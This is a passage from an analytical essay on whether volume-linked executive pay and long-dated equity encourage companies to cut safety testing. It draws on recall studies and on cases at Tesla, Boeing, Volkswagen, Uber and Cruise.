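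The effect can reverse once the options have gained value. According to Chief Executive's *Stock Market's Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs*, a later study found that executives with large paper gains become preoccupied with protecting them, though new grants still encourage some risk. If the share price in the example had already reached $60, the executive could lose a gain of $20 on each option if the launch failed. Options are therefore most likely to reduce safety margins when the share price is near or below the exercise price.

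### A launch decision in numbers

In a hypothetical case, an executive will receive a $1 billion award if her company reaches a volume milestone. The product is ready to sell, but her engineers want six more months of testing, which would cut the chance of a serious failure from 5% to 2%. A failure would lower the share price and reduce the value of her award by 40%.

Delaying the launch costs the executive $40 million because her money arrives later. It also raises her chance of missing the deadline by three percentage points, an expected loss of another $30 million.

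- Cost to her of waiting: $40 million + $30 million = $70 million
- Benefit to her of waiting: (5% − 2%) × 40% × $1,000 million = $12 million

The executive is $58 million better off if she launches now. The result is different when we count everyone, including customers and bystanders. Suppose a failure would do $5 billion of harm, while a six-month delay would cost $80 million in lost sales and delayed benefits to customers.

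- Cost to everyone of waiting: $80 million
- Benefit to everyone of waiting: (5% − 2%) × $5,000 million = $150 million

Waiting would be better by $70 million, and she launches anyway.

Waiting costs her 7% of the award and saves her 1.2%. Those percentages would be the same if the award were worth $10 million, so its size doesn't affect her financial calculation. Size matters only when she weighs the money against motives outside the contract, such as her conscience or her reputation. She may set aside a scruple for a gain of $58 million but not for $580,000.

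The cost of delay matters most, as the table shows by changing one or two inputs at a time.

| Change to the example | Waiting costs her | Waiting saves her | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70 million | $12 million | Launch |
| A failure takes the whole award | $70 million | $30 million | Launch |
| No deadline | $40 million | $12 million | Launch |
| No deadline, and a failure takes the whole award | $40 million | $30 million | Launch |
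| No deadline, and she discounts later money at 2% a year instead of 8% | $10 million | $12 million | Wait |
| Testing cuts the chance of failure from 25% to 5% | $70 million | $80 million | Wait |

Even if a failure meant losing her entire award, the executive would not wait, because testing would certainly delay the launch to prevent an unlikely failure. With the other inputs unchanged, testing would have to reduce the chance of failure by more than 17.5 percentage points for her to choose it. A patient executive with no deadline would wait even without a safety clause in her contract.

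Whether launching now is right for the public depends mainly on how much harm a failure would do. If the damage would be less than about $2.7 billion, launching now is right for everyone, and the executive's pay has not distorted her decision. The critics' case is therefore strongest for products that can seriously harm people outside the company, and weak for products whose failures mostly annoy their users.

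The example leaves out any shares she already owns and the chance that she would lose her job over a failure. Both would give her more reason to wait if she expected a failure to become public while she still had the shares or the job.

### Companies that land just above their goals

The example assumes that executives will change a business decision to reach a pay goal. *Compensation goals and firm performance* (Bennett, Bettis and colleagues, 2017) provides good evidence for this. It compares companies' reported results with the targets in their chief executives' pay contracts, using 5,810 grants at 974 large US companies from 2006 to 2012. More results fell just above the targets than just below them, whereas the numbers should be about equal if nobody steered towards the targets.

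The excess is small but clear. In the 2016 draft of the paper, random samples of 50 results had on average 0.45 more results in a narrow band just above the target than in the matching band below it, or about one extra result in every 110. The excess was almost twice as large for earnings-per-share goals. In a second analysis, a pay goal in a given band raised the probability of another company's result landing there by 20%.

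The draft also shows that companies that barely met an earnings-per-share goal had increased research and development by about 0.07% of total assets, compared with 0.18% at companies that barely missed. The companies that barely met the goal had also made more favourable accounting adjustments. Companies that barely met a profit goal had kept selling and administrative spending almost flat, while it rose at those that barely missed.

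This evidence suggests that executives manage results to meet their targets and that some cut spending to do it, but it doesn't show that they cut safety. A research budget may pay for crash tests, but it also pays for new engines and cheaper batteries, and the data do not separate them. Bennett and colleagues did not measure recalls or injuries. They also warn that their comparison of companies above and below a goal is not causal, and that some of the bunching could come from executives working harder as they approached a target. Evidence about safety would require a similar comparison of test hours, waived checks or later recalls.

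The study also provides only indirect evidence about volume awards, because the closest thing to a volume milestone in its data is a sales goal. The draft's main test showed no significant bunching at sales goals, although another test showed a little. Gopalan (2017), a co-author, writes in a summary of the published study that there was none, and suggests that a shortfall in sales is harder to make up than a shortfall in profit. These results are awkward for the critics. They can reply that an early launch is one of the few ways to make up a shortfall in units, but the study did not cover launches.

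It is also uncertain whether pay caused the bunching. Most of the grants had no jump in pay at the target. Missing the target more than doubled a chief executive's chance of losing the job the next year, though this estimate rests on only 31 forced departures. The main test found bunching for grants that paid cash but not for grants that paid shares, while the second method found it for both. Half the grants paid out in full within about 11 months, so the results apply more to annual bonuses than to an award like Musk's.

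### Executives who may not need the money

A founder who already owns billions of dollars in shares may not care about another $58 million. He may want to launch early because he believes in the product or because he has promised it in public. If so, he would do the same on a fixed salary, and changing his pay would not improve the safety margin.

This is a serious objection, and the bunching study does not resolve it because most of the chief executives in the study were not founders of that kind. But a board that makes the objection has to explain why it granted the award. The award serves no purpose unless money affects the founder's decisions, and if money affects them enough to speed up deployment, it can presumably affect testing too.

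An award may also matter to a founder who doesn't care about the money, because it can give him more control of the company. Musk, for example, gains votes with each tranche he earns. Money may matter more to the staff below him, who are not billionaires, and their goals may follow from his.

A stronger form of the objection is that pay is only one influence among several. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises researchers who applied Kerr's idea but reduced an organisation's rewards to its bonus plan, ignoring the other ways companies direct behaviour. Jensen himself cites an experiment in which people gamed a goal with no money attached, apparently for the satisfaction of meeting it. A company that removed the volume milestone from its chief executive's contract but still displayed it throughout its offices might see little change.

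### Boards that trust the product

Another reply is that boards choose volume goals when they already know the product is good. A company with a proven, well-tested car has no need to reward executives for safety, and its main problem is building and selling more cars. Companies with volume pay could then have safer products, and a simple comparison between companies might even make volume pay look protective.

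Holmstrom and Milgrom note that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing and that factories which use them often monitor quality closely. By analogy, a board with a strong release gate could pay for volume without much danger, because the executive could not trade testing for speed. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, go further. They argue that Kerr's "folly" of rewarding one goal while hoping for another is often sensible, because organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals.

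The reply works better when the board sets the goal after the product is in production. It fits Tesla's vehicle milestone, since the company had delivered millions of cars before it made the award. It fits the robot milestone badly, because Tesla had no robot in production at the time and its directors could not have known how safe one would be. When a product does not yet exist, the board relies on whoever will test it later, and the executive who earns the award may have authority over those people.

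### The investors who opposed Tesla's award

Some shareholders campaigned against Musk's award and set out their reasons in an October 2025 letter to fellow shareholders, SOC Investment Group's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025). The signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, several state treasurers and the New York City comptroller on behalf of three of the city's pension funds. SHARE (2025), a Canadian group that also signed, published the letter on its site.

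The investors' main complaint about the volume milestones was that they were too easy. Tesla could reach the vehicle target without reversing its recent fall in sales, and the subscription target without unsupervised driving. Musk could also increase subscriptions by cutting the price or including the software with every car. The robots could be designed by another company, and the robotaxis did not have to make a profit. The investors did not trust Tesla's directors, many of whom they considered too close to Musk, to interpret these terms strictly.

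They also objected to the dilution of other shareholders. They calculated that the award and an earlier interim grant could raise Musk's voting power from 13.6% to 24.9%. They noted that a milestone would still count if the company's performance later collapsed, and complained that the award did not require Musk to focus on Tesla rather than his other companies.

The letter criticises the board for delayed progress on full self-driving and compares Tesla unfavourably with Waymo, which already had driverless taxis in several cities. It does not list safety among its reasons or argue that the milestones would lead Tesla to test less or launch too soon.

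The investors' and safety critics' complaints conflict. If the milestones are as easy as the investors believe, Musk can delay a launch and still collect the award. A stricter award, with a subscription target that counted only cars able to drive without supervision, would address the investors' objection but give him a much stronger reason to decide early that the driver was no longer needed.

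## The case that long-dated equity already disciplines safety

Defenders of long-dated equity think its critics look at too short a period. An unsafe product loses customers, attracts regulators and leads to lawsuits, all of which reduce profit. A share price is a forecast of future profit, so it should fall as soon as investors learn of a fault, long before the company pays the last claim. An executive who has to keep her shares for years will still own them when the price falls.

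On this view, the board also doesn't have to measure the safety margin, which it can't do anyway. Customers, journalists, rivals and investors who bet against the company have reasons to look for faults, and what they find moves the share price. A safety score in a bonus plan covers only the risks that the board listed in advance. Executives can probably also game a score more easily than they can fool the market for seven years.

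### How Tesla's board defended the award

Tesla's board made a version of this argument before the November 2025 vote on Musk's award. Its investor presentation, part of Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025) filings, called the award "100% aligned with shareholders" and said that "our stock performance captures both economic performance and risk management". If the share price captures the risk of a dangerous product, the award needs no separate safety condition.

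In a CNBC interview that Tesla filed on 27 October, board chair Robyn Denholm stressed that Musk would get no economic value from the award for at least seven and a half years, even if he met milestones in the first five. Asked about robotaxis, she said "Safety is our number one priority" and pointed to the safety driver Tesla still kept in each car. A Morgan Stanley analyst had written that only Tesla's own caution seemed to keep it from removing that driver. If so, Tesla was choosing to delay a launch while its chief executive owned a large stake, as defenders of long-dated equity would predict. But the software may not have been ready, and shareholders had not yet approved the award.

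ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise shareholders on how to vote, both recommended rejecting Musk's pay award at Tesla. Tesla replied that their analysis "cannot distinguish between innovation and risk" because it measures every company against the same benchmarks. It added that both firms had acknowledged how demanding the targets were and how much shareholders would gain if Musk met them. The dispute was about the award's size and the dilution of other shareholders. Tesla did not discuss product safety in its reply, so it did not explain to shareholders how a thin safety margin would affect the share price.

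Denholm also told CNBC that for Musk the award was "less about compensation and more about the voting influence", and that the board would have given him the votes without the money if it could. This weakens the defence, because he receives the votes as soon as he earns a tranche, and the long wait applies to the money, which by the board's own account matters less to him.

Tesla's engineers may be careful for reasons other than money. On an investment podcast that Musk shared during the campaign, and whose transcript Tesla filed, the investor Brett Winton praised them for making small safety improvements that would save a life without selling another car. If he is right, Tesla's safety culture does not depend on sales. But customers don't pay for the safety work he describes, so it is hard to rely on the share price to reward it.

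### When a delay costs lives

Another argument for moving quickly does not depend on who owns shares. If a new product is safer than what it replaces, delaying its approval leads to avoidable deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, estimated the number of such deaths for driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios.

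| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale in | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars save more lives because Kalra and Groves assume that the cars get safer as they accumulate miles. By 2035 the early cars are about 90% safer than today's human drivers, five years before the late cars go on sale. The researchers ran 500 scenarios with different rates of adoption and improvement. An earlier launch saved more lives over the long term in all of them and over the near term in most.

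Hardly any of that benefit comes at the start. About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024. If cars that were 10% safer than human drivers covered 1% of all miles, they would prevent about 39 deaths a year, but if the company had misjudged them and they were 10% more dangerous, they would cause about 39 more. The case for launching depends on knowing which is true, and Kalra pointed out that there was no accepted way to tell.

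Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a driverless fleet is as safe as human drivers. Americans drive about 84 million miles for each road death, so a fleet would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without one to establish, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than the average driver. Tesla's driverless cars had covered about two million miles by the end of September 2026. Injuries are much more common, so comparing injury crashes takes far fewer miles.

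The launch dates in RAND's scenarios are also 20 years apart, and the delay applies to every manufacturer. The gap of 520,000 lives averages 26,000 for each year of delay, but a single company that tests for six more months delays only its own cars. Supervised driving can supply some of the learning in the meantime. Kalra herself thought the cars should launch when they were between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect, because a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry. Her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and RAND states that he had no influence on the work.

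Even so, the critics have to take the argument seriously. A manufacturer earns nothing from the pedestrians a safer car avoids hitting, so it may have too little reason to launch a safe product early, just as it may have too little reason to hold back a dangerous one. Volume pay could then push in the right direction. In the launch-or-wait example, launching at once would have been right for everyone if the delay had cost more than $150 million instead of $80 million, and a few dozen avoidable deaths could easily account for the difference. The argument is much weaker for a household robot. Denholm told CNBC that Optimus can fold laundry, and automating that job would save very few lives.

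### How far shares fall after a recall

The claim that investors punish unsafe products is easier to test. Economists compare how a company's share price moves around a recall with how it normally moves, and call the difference an abnormal return. The best-known study of this kind, Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), examined car and drug recalls. For major car recalls between 1967 and 1981, the abnormal return from the day before the announcement to the day after was -0.81%.

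That was still several times the direct cost of the recall. *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988) puts the ratio at nearly seven, while *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) puts it at twelve. Jarrell and Peltzman concluded that shareholders bore at least the direct costs, so in that limited sense deterrence was not too weak. However, direct costs are mainly letters to owners, parts and labour, so a company can lose twelve times that amount and still lose less than the victims of the defect.

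Other researchers soon challenged the result. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) published a re-examination under the same title in the same journal. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, studied 91 major recalls by the four big US carmakers, excluding any that the *Wall Street Journal* had foreshadowed in the previous year. They found a similar initial drop of 0.64% over two days, but the shares more than recovered about a week later, rising by 1.11%. They acknowledged that the rebound might be an anomaly.

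Reactions also varied widely around the average. In about 40% of cases, the shares rose when the company announced the recall. The only clear fall was in 1977–78, when shares dropped 1.46% over two days. At the time, the US road safety regulator was enforcing the recall law vigorously, and Chrysler was at growing risk of bankruptcy. Investors seem to have reacted most when a regulator gave them reason to, which weakens the case for treating the market as a substitute for regulation.

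Evidence from the meat industry gives some support to the defenders of long-dated equity. Shares in meat and poultry companies fell 0.63% on average within five days of a recall, but 1.15% when the product was a health hazard, according to Pork Business' *Meat and Poultry Recalls*. Investors appear to distinguish dangerous faults from harmless ones.

An executive with $50 million of stock would lose $320,000 to $405,000 if a recall lowered the share price by 0.64% to 0.81%, and $2.6 million from the average launch delay. The comparison is rough, because carmakers are large and announce recalls often, while the companies that reported delays came from many industries and some depended heavily on one product. But if even part of the difference is real, an executive who watches her share price would expect to lose more from announcing a delay than from a later recall.

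### What the Pinto earned by launching early

A fall in the share price deters a company only if it outweighs what the company gained from the unsafe product. Bromiley and Marcus wrote the expected gain as

G = I − P × C

where I is the extra income from selling the car with its defect, P is the probability of a recall and C is what the recall costs. They then estimated each term for the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank led to a recall of 1.5 million cars in 1978. All the figures are in 1981 dollars.

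Ford had developed the car in 38 months instead of the usual 43. It saved $16.5 million to $34.5 million by leaving the tank as it was, and earned another $12.4 million to $20.1 million in profit by launching five to eight months sooner than a redesign would have allowed. Legal claims cost Ford $23.6 million to $33.6 million. Before the cost of the recall, it was still $5.3 million to $21 million better off.

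| Cost of the recall to Ford | Chance of a recall at which the defect stops paying |
|---|---|
| Direct costs and lost sales, $34 million to $151 million | 14% to 16% |
| Average fall in share price, 0.64%, or $27 million | 20% to nearly 80% |
| Fall in share price in 1977–78, 1.46%, or $61 million | 9% to 34% |

Bromiley and Marcus thought the chance of a recall might be below 10%, since an engineering choice must first create a hazard and the hazard must then lead to a recall. Between 1981 and 1987, only seven of the regulator's 29 recall requests for US vehicles led to any recall. These are rough estimates for one car, and a modern court might award far more. Still, they show why the size of the share-price fall can't settle the question alone, because a company also considers how likely the fall is and what it will earn in the meantime.

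### What a reputation is worth

The share-price studies measure a few days around an announcement. Jovanovic's more recent work asks how much care a company takes over many years when its reputation is at stake. In his model, customers can't see this care and judge a company by how long it has gone without a recall. After a recall they pay less for its products, and the price recovers slowly. The company's level of care, x, is then

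x = (v − k) + c

Here v is the company's market value, k is the cost of its physical capital and c is the compensation it owes customers for a defect. Its reputation is worth v − k, so its level of care equals the value of the reputation it would lose from a defect plus the compensation it would owe.

Jovanovic fitted the model to US transport equipment companies from 1978 to 2007. Reputation made up about 8.3% of their value. He calculates that reputation produced only 26% of the welfare customers would have had if contracts could specify the level of care. Closing the gap would take a tax on each recall equal to 60% of an average company's value, plus a production subsidy. These numbers depend heavily on the model, but its main simplification favours the defenders, because it counts harm to customers, whom the company compensates in full, but not harm to bystanders.

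The equation also implies that a new company with no reputation yet, for which v equals k, takes only as much care as the compensation requires. The same is true of a company that has just had a recall.

Evidence from toys suggests that a fault in one product sometimes does little damage to the rest of a company's brand, so a new product is not necessarily safer because it comes from a famous company. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, found that when a manufacturer recalled one type of toy in 2007, its other types did not lose a disproportionate amount of sales. Manufacturers that had recalled nothing also lost sales.

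### What longer vesting can and cannot repair

A pedestrian injured by a robotaxi isn't a customer, so she can't take her business elsewhere. Her injury lowers the share price only to the extent that courts, regulators or public anger make the company pay for it. By 1978 the regulator had linked the Pinto's fuel tank to 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries. Ford's highest estimated legal bill and the average share-price loss add up to about $61 million. That total would match the harm only if each death were valued at about $2.2 million and the serious injuries at nothing. Longer vesting doesn't fix this, because it ties the executive's pay to the company's loss, which is too small.

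Long-dated equity doesn't discipline executives for harm that exceeds the company's value. If a company worth $2 billion causes $5 billion of harm, its shareholders can lose only $2 billion, and the remaining $3 billion costs the executive nothing however long she holds her shares. Jovanovic's model avoids this case by assuming that a recall costs less than the company's capital. Tesla is worth well over a trillion dollars and could pay for almost any accident, so the limit matters more for start-ups. But Musk's award has a much nearer limit, because its shares are worth nothing to him below $334.09 each, a market value of about $1.25 trillion. Any further fall would reduce only the value of his other Tesla shares.

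Longer vesting works best on defects that are discovered late. If investors discover a defect in the third year, an executive who could sell after one year may have escaped the loss, while one who must wait five years will not. Even five years can be too short. Ford recalled the Pinto nearly eight years after putting it on sale, and Bromiley and Marcus cite government audits that found delays of up to seven years in defect investigations. Musk's holding period also runs from the day he earns a tranche, and later Tesla launches do not extend it. If Tesla released a version of its driving software in 2032, shares he had earned in September 2028 would be exposed to the consequences for only about a year.

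A long wait can even weaken the deterrent if the share price recovers. An executive who can't sell for five years has no reason to care about a drop that lasts a week. Such a drop would also do little to delay a market-value milestone. A fall of 0.64% that disappeared after six trading days would lower Tesla's six-month average by about 0.03%. Long-dated equity makes executives care about lasting damage to the company, and Bromiley and Marcus's evidence suggests that ordinary recalls often cause no lasting damage.

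Investors may also bid up the shares at launch, before there is enough crash data to know whether the product is safe. Vesting helps because the executive can't sell at the peak and will probably still hold the shares when the safety record becomes clear. But if the launch lifts Tesla's market value for long enough to earn Musk a tranche of shares, a later collapse would reduce their value without taking away his votes.

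### How much of the harm reaches the award

The defenders and the critics can agree on all of this and still disagree about a particular launch, because they expect different amounts of the harm to reach the executive. Her expected saving from more testing is

reduction in the chance of failure × chance that the fault becomes public while she holds the shares × lasting fall in the award's value

In the launch-or-wait example, waiting was worth $12 million to the executive, on the generous assumption that every fault became public in time. It would be worth $6 million if only half of them did. If all of them did but a failure cut her award by 0.81%, as in the recalls Jarrell and Peltzman studied, instead of 40%, waiting would be worth about $240,000. The delay cost her $40 million even without a deadline.

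Defenders of long-dated equity have in mind cases such as a fatal fault in a company's only product, which could do far more damage than an ordinary car recall. Whether they are right about a given award depends on how soon faults in that product usually come to light, how far the shares fall and stay down, and how much of the harm to outsiders the company pays for before the executive can sell.

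## Evidence from vehicles and aircraft

To tell whether an accident supports the critics' case, we need to know what the company paid its executives for, what happened to the testing or the launch date, and whether the pay influenced either one. Companies publish what their top executives earn, and accident investigators publish what they learn about testing. Evidence of a connection is much harder to find, because pay committees don't write about crashes and investigators usually look for more immediate causes than executive pay.

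### Boeing's award for the return of the 737 MAX

Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, repeatedly missed his targets for ending the ban, and the board removed him, Air Freight News reported. David Calhoun took over on 13 January 2020. His contract offered an award of about $7 million for staying at Boeing and meeting several business milestones, including the "full safe return to service of the 737 MAX", according to finanzen.at (2020).

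InsuranceNewsNet's *Boeing CEO Dave Calhoun must meet long list of goals* gives the milestones in more detail. Regulators around the world had to clear the MAX, and Boeing had to return almost 800 grounded aircraft safely to service. Its other goals included putting the 777X, a new long-haul airliner, into service and increasing its production, flying a spacecraft with a crew, and reaching key stages on a military trainer jet and a refuelling drone. Calhoun would forfeit the award if Boeing had not substantially met all the milestones by the end of 2023.

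Senators Edward Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Tammy Baldwin wrote to Boeing's board to question Calhoun's incentive award. According to As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group, they were particularly concerned that part of his pay depended on when MAX deliveries resumed, because they believed Boeing had rushed the aircraft the first time in pursuit of profit. Democratic lawmakers asked Boeing to cancel the award so that he would have no incentive to hurry. BusinessWorld's *Boeing won't cancel CEO incentive award* reports that Boeing refused. The company said Calhoun would have to serve for several years to collect the money, and that a new clawback policy covered misconduct that compromised product safety.

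The critics had good reason to distrust the word "safe". The board would decide whether the return was safe, and the only outside test on the list was regulatory clearance, which the MAX had also had before both crashes. A few months of flying couldn't show that the plane was safe either, since the MAX entered service in May 2017 and flew for 17 months before the first crash. Calhoun could therefore have met this milestone with a thin safety margin if nothing went wrong before the board decided. Accepting a thin margin isn't necessarily misconduct, so the clawback might not have applied.

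The timing of the award put much less pressure on Calhoun. He had to meet all the milestones to be paid, so a delay to the MAX would cost him money only if the MAX became the last milestone outstanding. The US aviation regulator cleared the aircraft in November 2020, three years before the deadline. If Boeing had spent another six months on tests, he would have lost nothing under this award.

The 777X milestone proved more important. It required the aircraft to enter service and deliveries to rise, but did not mention safety. In April 2022 Boeing postponed the first delivery to 2025 because certification was taking longer than planned. In 2023 it disclosed that Calhoun would not receive the $7 million. Some earlier reports can suggest that he did. MarketBeat (2021), for example, includes the stock in his 2020 pay, but that figure was the estimated value of a grant that had not yet vested.

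Boeing delayed a launch even though the delay cost its chief executive a $7 million award. But regulators strongly influenced the date, and the award was modest compared with the $30 million in stock grants that Fortune (2024) reports for Calhoun in 2023 alone. The delay also doesn't show how the award affected Boeing's work before it went to the regulators, when a thinner safety margin would be hardest for outsiders to notice.

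### Growth goals at Volkswagen and Toyota

Volkswagen tied pay to volume more directly. From 2010 its management board had a long-term bonus based on the goals of the company's Strategy 2018. Volkswagen's pay report for 2014, *Board of Management Remuneration*, describes the formula. The company added three indices, for customer satisfaction, staff and growth, and multiplied the sum by a fourth for financial returns. It calculated the growth index from market share and deliveries to customers. If the return on sales was 1.5% or less, the score for the year was zero. The bonus depended on the average score over four years.

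Martin Winterkorn chaired Volkswagen's management board and was also responsible for research and development, so the executive with the largest growth bonus had authority over the engineers. He received €15.9 million for 2014.

| Part of Winterkorn's pay | 2014 | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | €1.9 million | Fixed |
| Individual bonus | €3.1 million | The supervisory board's view of his performance |
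| Business performance bonus | €6.3 million | Operating profit over two years |
| Long-term bonus | €4.5 million | The four indices over four years |

If the three added indices counted equally, growth accounted for about €1.5 million, or a little under a tenth of his pay. Even that overstates the incentive at the end of the period, because the long-term bonus had reached its cap of €4.5 million. Delivering more cars in 2014 would not have increased that year's long-term bonus, although it could still have raised the averages for later years. More sales could also raise operating profit, and the bonus tied to profit was larger than the long-term bonus.

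*First Goal of Strategy 2018 Achieved*, a company announcement reposted by myAutoWorld, celebrated Volkswagen's delivery of over ten million vehicles in 2014, four years earlier than planned. In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test, so the cars passed a limit they could not meet on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The exhaust harmed anyone who breathed it, and a customer satisfaction index would hardly have detected that harm.

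The timing is evidence against a simple link between the fraud and the bonus. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted that supervisors had turned to the software in about 2006, after concluding that they couldn't build a diesel engine that would meet the US limits and still sell well. The growth index was introduced four years later. It may have made the fraud harder to stop, because withdrawing the engine would by then have reduced the deliveries and market share that counted toward every management board member's bonus. But in its guilty plea, Volkswagen gave sales as the motive and didn't connect the fraud to anyone's bonus.

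Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, described a similar pressure in February 2010, after the company had recalled millions of cars over unintended acceleration. He told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Toyota had grown faster than it could develop its people and organisation, and that its traditional priorities of safety first, quality second and volume third had become confused. He did not connect this growth with executive pay, so his testimony supports only the weaker claim that a volume goal can take priority over safety.

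### Uber's milestone bonuses

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television programme on her phone. Business Insider later interviewed seven current and former members of the self-driving unit. Several sources described bonuses that rewarded some employees for reaching milestones quickly, with or without careful testing. One engineer who had since left blamed the bonus structure for everything that encouraged bad behaviour there. Uber replied that only a few people had milestone bonuses and that it had recently ended them.

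The unit had milestones to reach. Managers wanted the cars in Arizona to average 20 km between human interventions and were struggling to get there, according to a *New York Times* investigation relayed by Autofile. They also aimed to offer a driverless service by the end of the year. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, planned to visit in April, and they hoped to give him a smooth ride. CityLab (2018) reports that the cars had driven one million miles by September 2017 and two million by December.

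Part of that increase came from Uber cutting the crew of each test car from two operators to one in September and October 2017. Uber told the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, that this allowed it to run more cars, and that a new tablet had made it simple enough for one person to watch the road and record events. Drivers complained about the change. A manager emailed safety warnings to executives days before the crash, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018).

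The software also had a dangerous delay built in. When it detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real, because Uber was worried about false alarms. On the night of the crash, the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second.

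Business Insider's sources offered two explanations for restricting emergency manoeuvres. The engineers who imposed the restriction cited safety in an email, saying that sudden braking or swerving could startle other drivers. Another employee pointed out that gentler responses would also make the ride smoother. Two days before the engineers' email, a product manager had asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a big demonstration planned for the end of the year.

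The NTSB found that Uber's automated vehicle unit had no safety division, no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of its road tests, and no formal safety plan. In a letter to the road safety regulator, the NTSB identified two safety issues, neither of which concerned bonuses: Uber's inadequate safety culture and the need for risk management requirements when companies test automated vehicles on public roads.

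Uber came closer to making the connection itself when it acknowledged in a safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Like the rest of the industry, it had treated miles driven without human help as a sign of a smarter car, and an operator who knows that may hesitate to take the wheel. But a mileage target can have this effect even if no one earns a bonus from it. The unit's leaders also feared that Khosrowshahi would close the programme. Its directors earned around $1 million a year, so they would have had a strong reason to show quick progress even on a fixed salary.

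Uber was driving more test miles than ever rather than cutting its testing short, and the danger came from how it drove them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this when managers can count the miles but have no comparable measure of the care taken on each one. A board that wants more testing could make the same mistake by rewarding miles.

A later simulation by Uber also gives a rough idea of what a delay might have achieved. Uber re-ran the crash with software from September 2018, six months newer than the version in the car. The new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. By then the engineers knew which faults to fix, so a six-month delay before the crash might have achieved less. Still, the faults involved a common situation, as operators told the NTSB in interviews that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while testing.

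### Cruise and the decision not to ground the fleet

Part of the pay contract of Dan Ammann, chief executive of Cruise, the driverless taxi company that General Motors controlled, is public. FreightWaves' *CEO of GM’s self-driving unit stands to make $25 million in incentives* describes the award he received in early 2019. The award was 16,914 share units, worth $25.6 million at $1,515 each, which would vest only if the shares reached a market value set by Cruise's board and the company went public or changed hands within ten years. He also received options on 101,485 shares at the same price, which would gain $10.1 million for every $100 the shares rose.

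Cruise had said it would launch a robotaxi service by the end of 2019. In July of that year Ammann postponed the launch, saying the company needed more test miles. Cruise didn't begin operating fully driverless cars for the public until February 2022. Ammann's large award depended on market value, but it didn't stop him from delaying, which is what defenders of long-dated equity would expect. However, the award's deadline was years away, and a serious crash could have ruined the public offering he needed.

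Ammann left before the launch, and Kyle Vogt, a Cruise executive, replaced him in December 2021 (General Motors, *Leadership Changes at Cruise*, 2021). Fortune (2022) reports that Ammann was believed to be concentrating on taking Cruise public while Mary Barra, General Motors' chief executive, wanted more help with the company's own cars. His award may have contributed to that disagreement, since his share units were worthless to him without a public offering or a sale.

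SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, had agreed to invest another $1.35 billion once Cruise began operating fully driverless cars. This condition resembled a launch milestone in a pay contract, except that the money went to the company. The sum was more than 50 times the value of Ammann's share units, and it would have put pressure on Cruise to launch even if every executive had been on a flat salary.

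On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent thought the collision may have been unavoidable, but it attributed the dragging to the software, which wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and so moved the car to find a place to stop. Exponent also thought an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating.

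The next day, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether the company should ground the fleet until its cars could better detect people underneath them or beyond the area immediately around them. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", an extremely rare event. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permit over the danger the cars posed and what the company had failed to tell regulators.

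This is an unusually clear example of executives declining to pause a deployment, but the public documents on the case do not include Vogt's pay terms, which would help show what he stood to lose by pausing. General Motors' *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) lists the 2023 pay of five executives, none of them Vogt. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but its task was to examine how Cruise dealt with regulators, and it left the company's safety processes to technical experts. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the law firm's clients included General Motors and that its report contains nothing about the parent company's internal discussions. Any pressure from General Motors to expand the fleet would therefore have been outside the inquiry.

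General Motors' executive pay plan gave its executives little direct reason to rush Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, in 2023. Half of their annual bonus depended on a profit measure that excluded Cruise, so Cruise's losses or a pause in its service would not have changed that half. Chief executive Mary Barra's bonus for the year was $5.25 million, against a target of $4.2 million. For 2024 the board added an autonomous-vehicle measure worth 5% of the target bonus, or $210,000 on a $4.2 million target.

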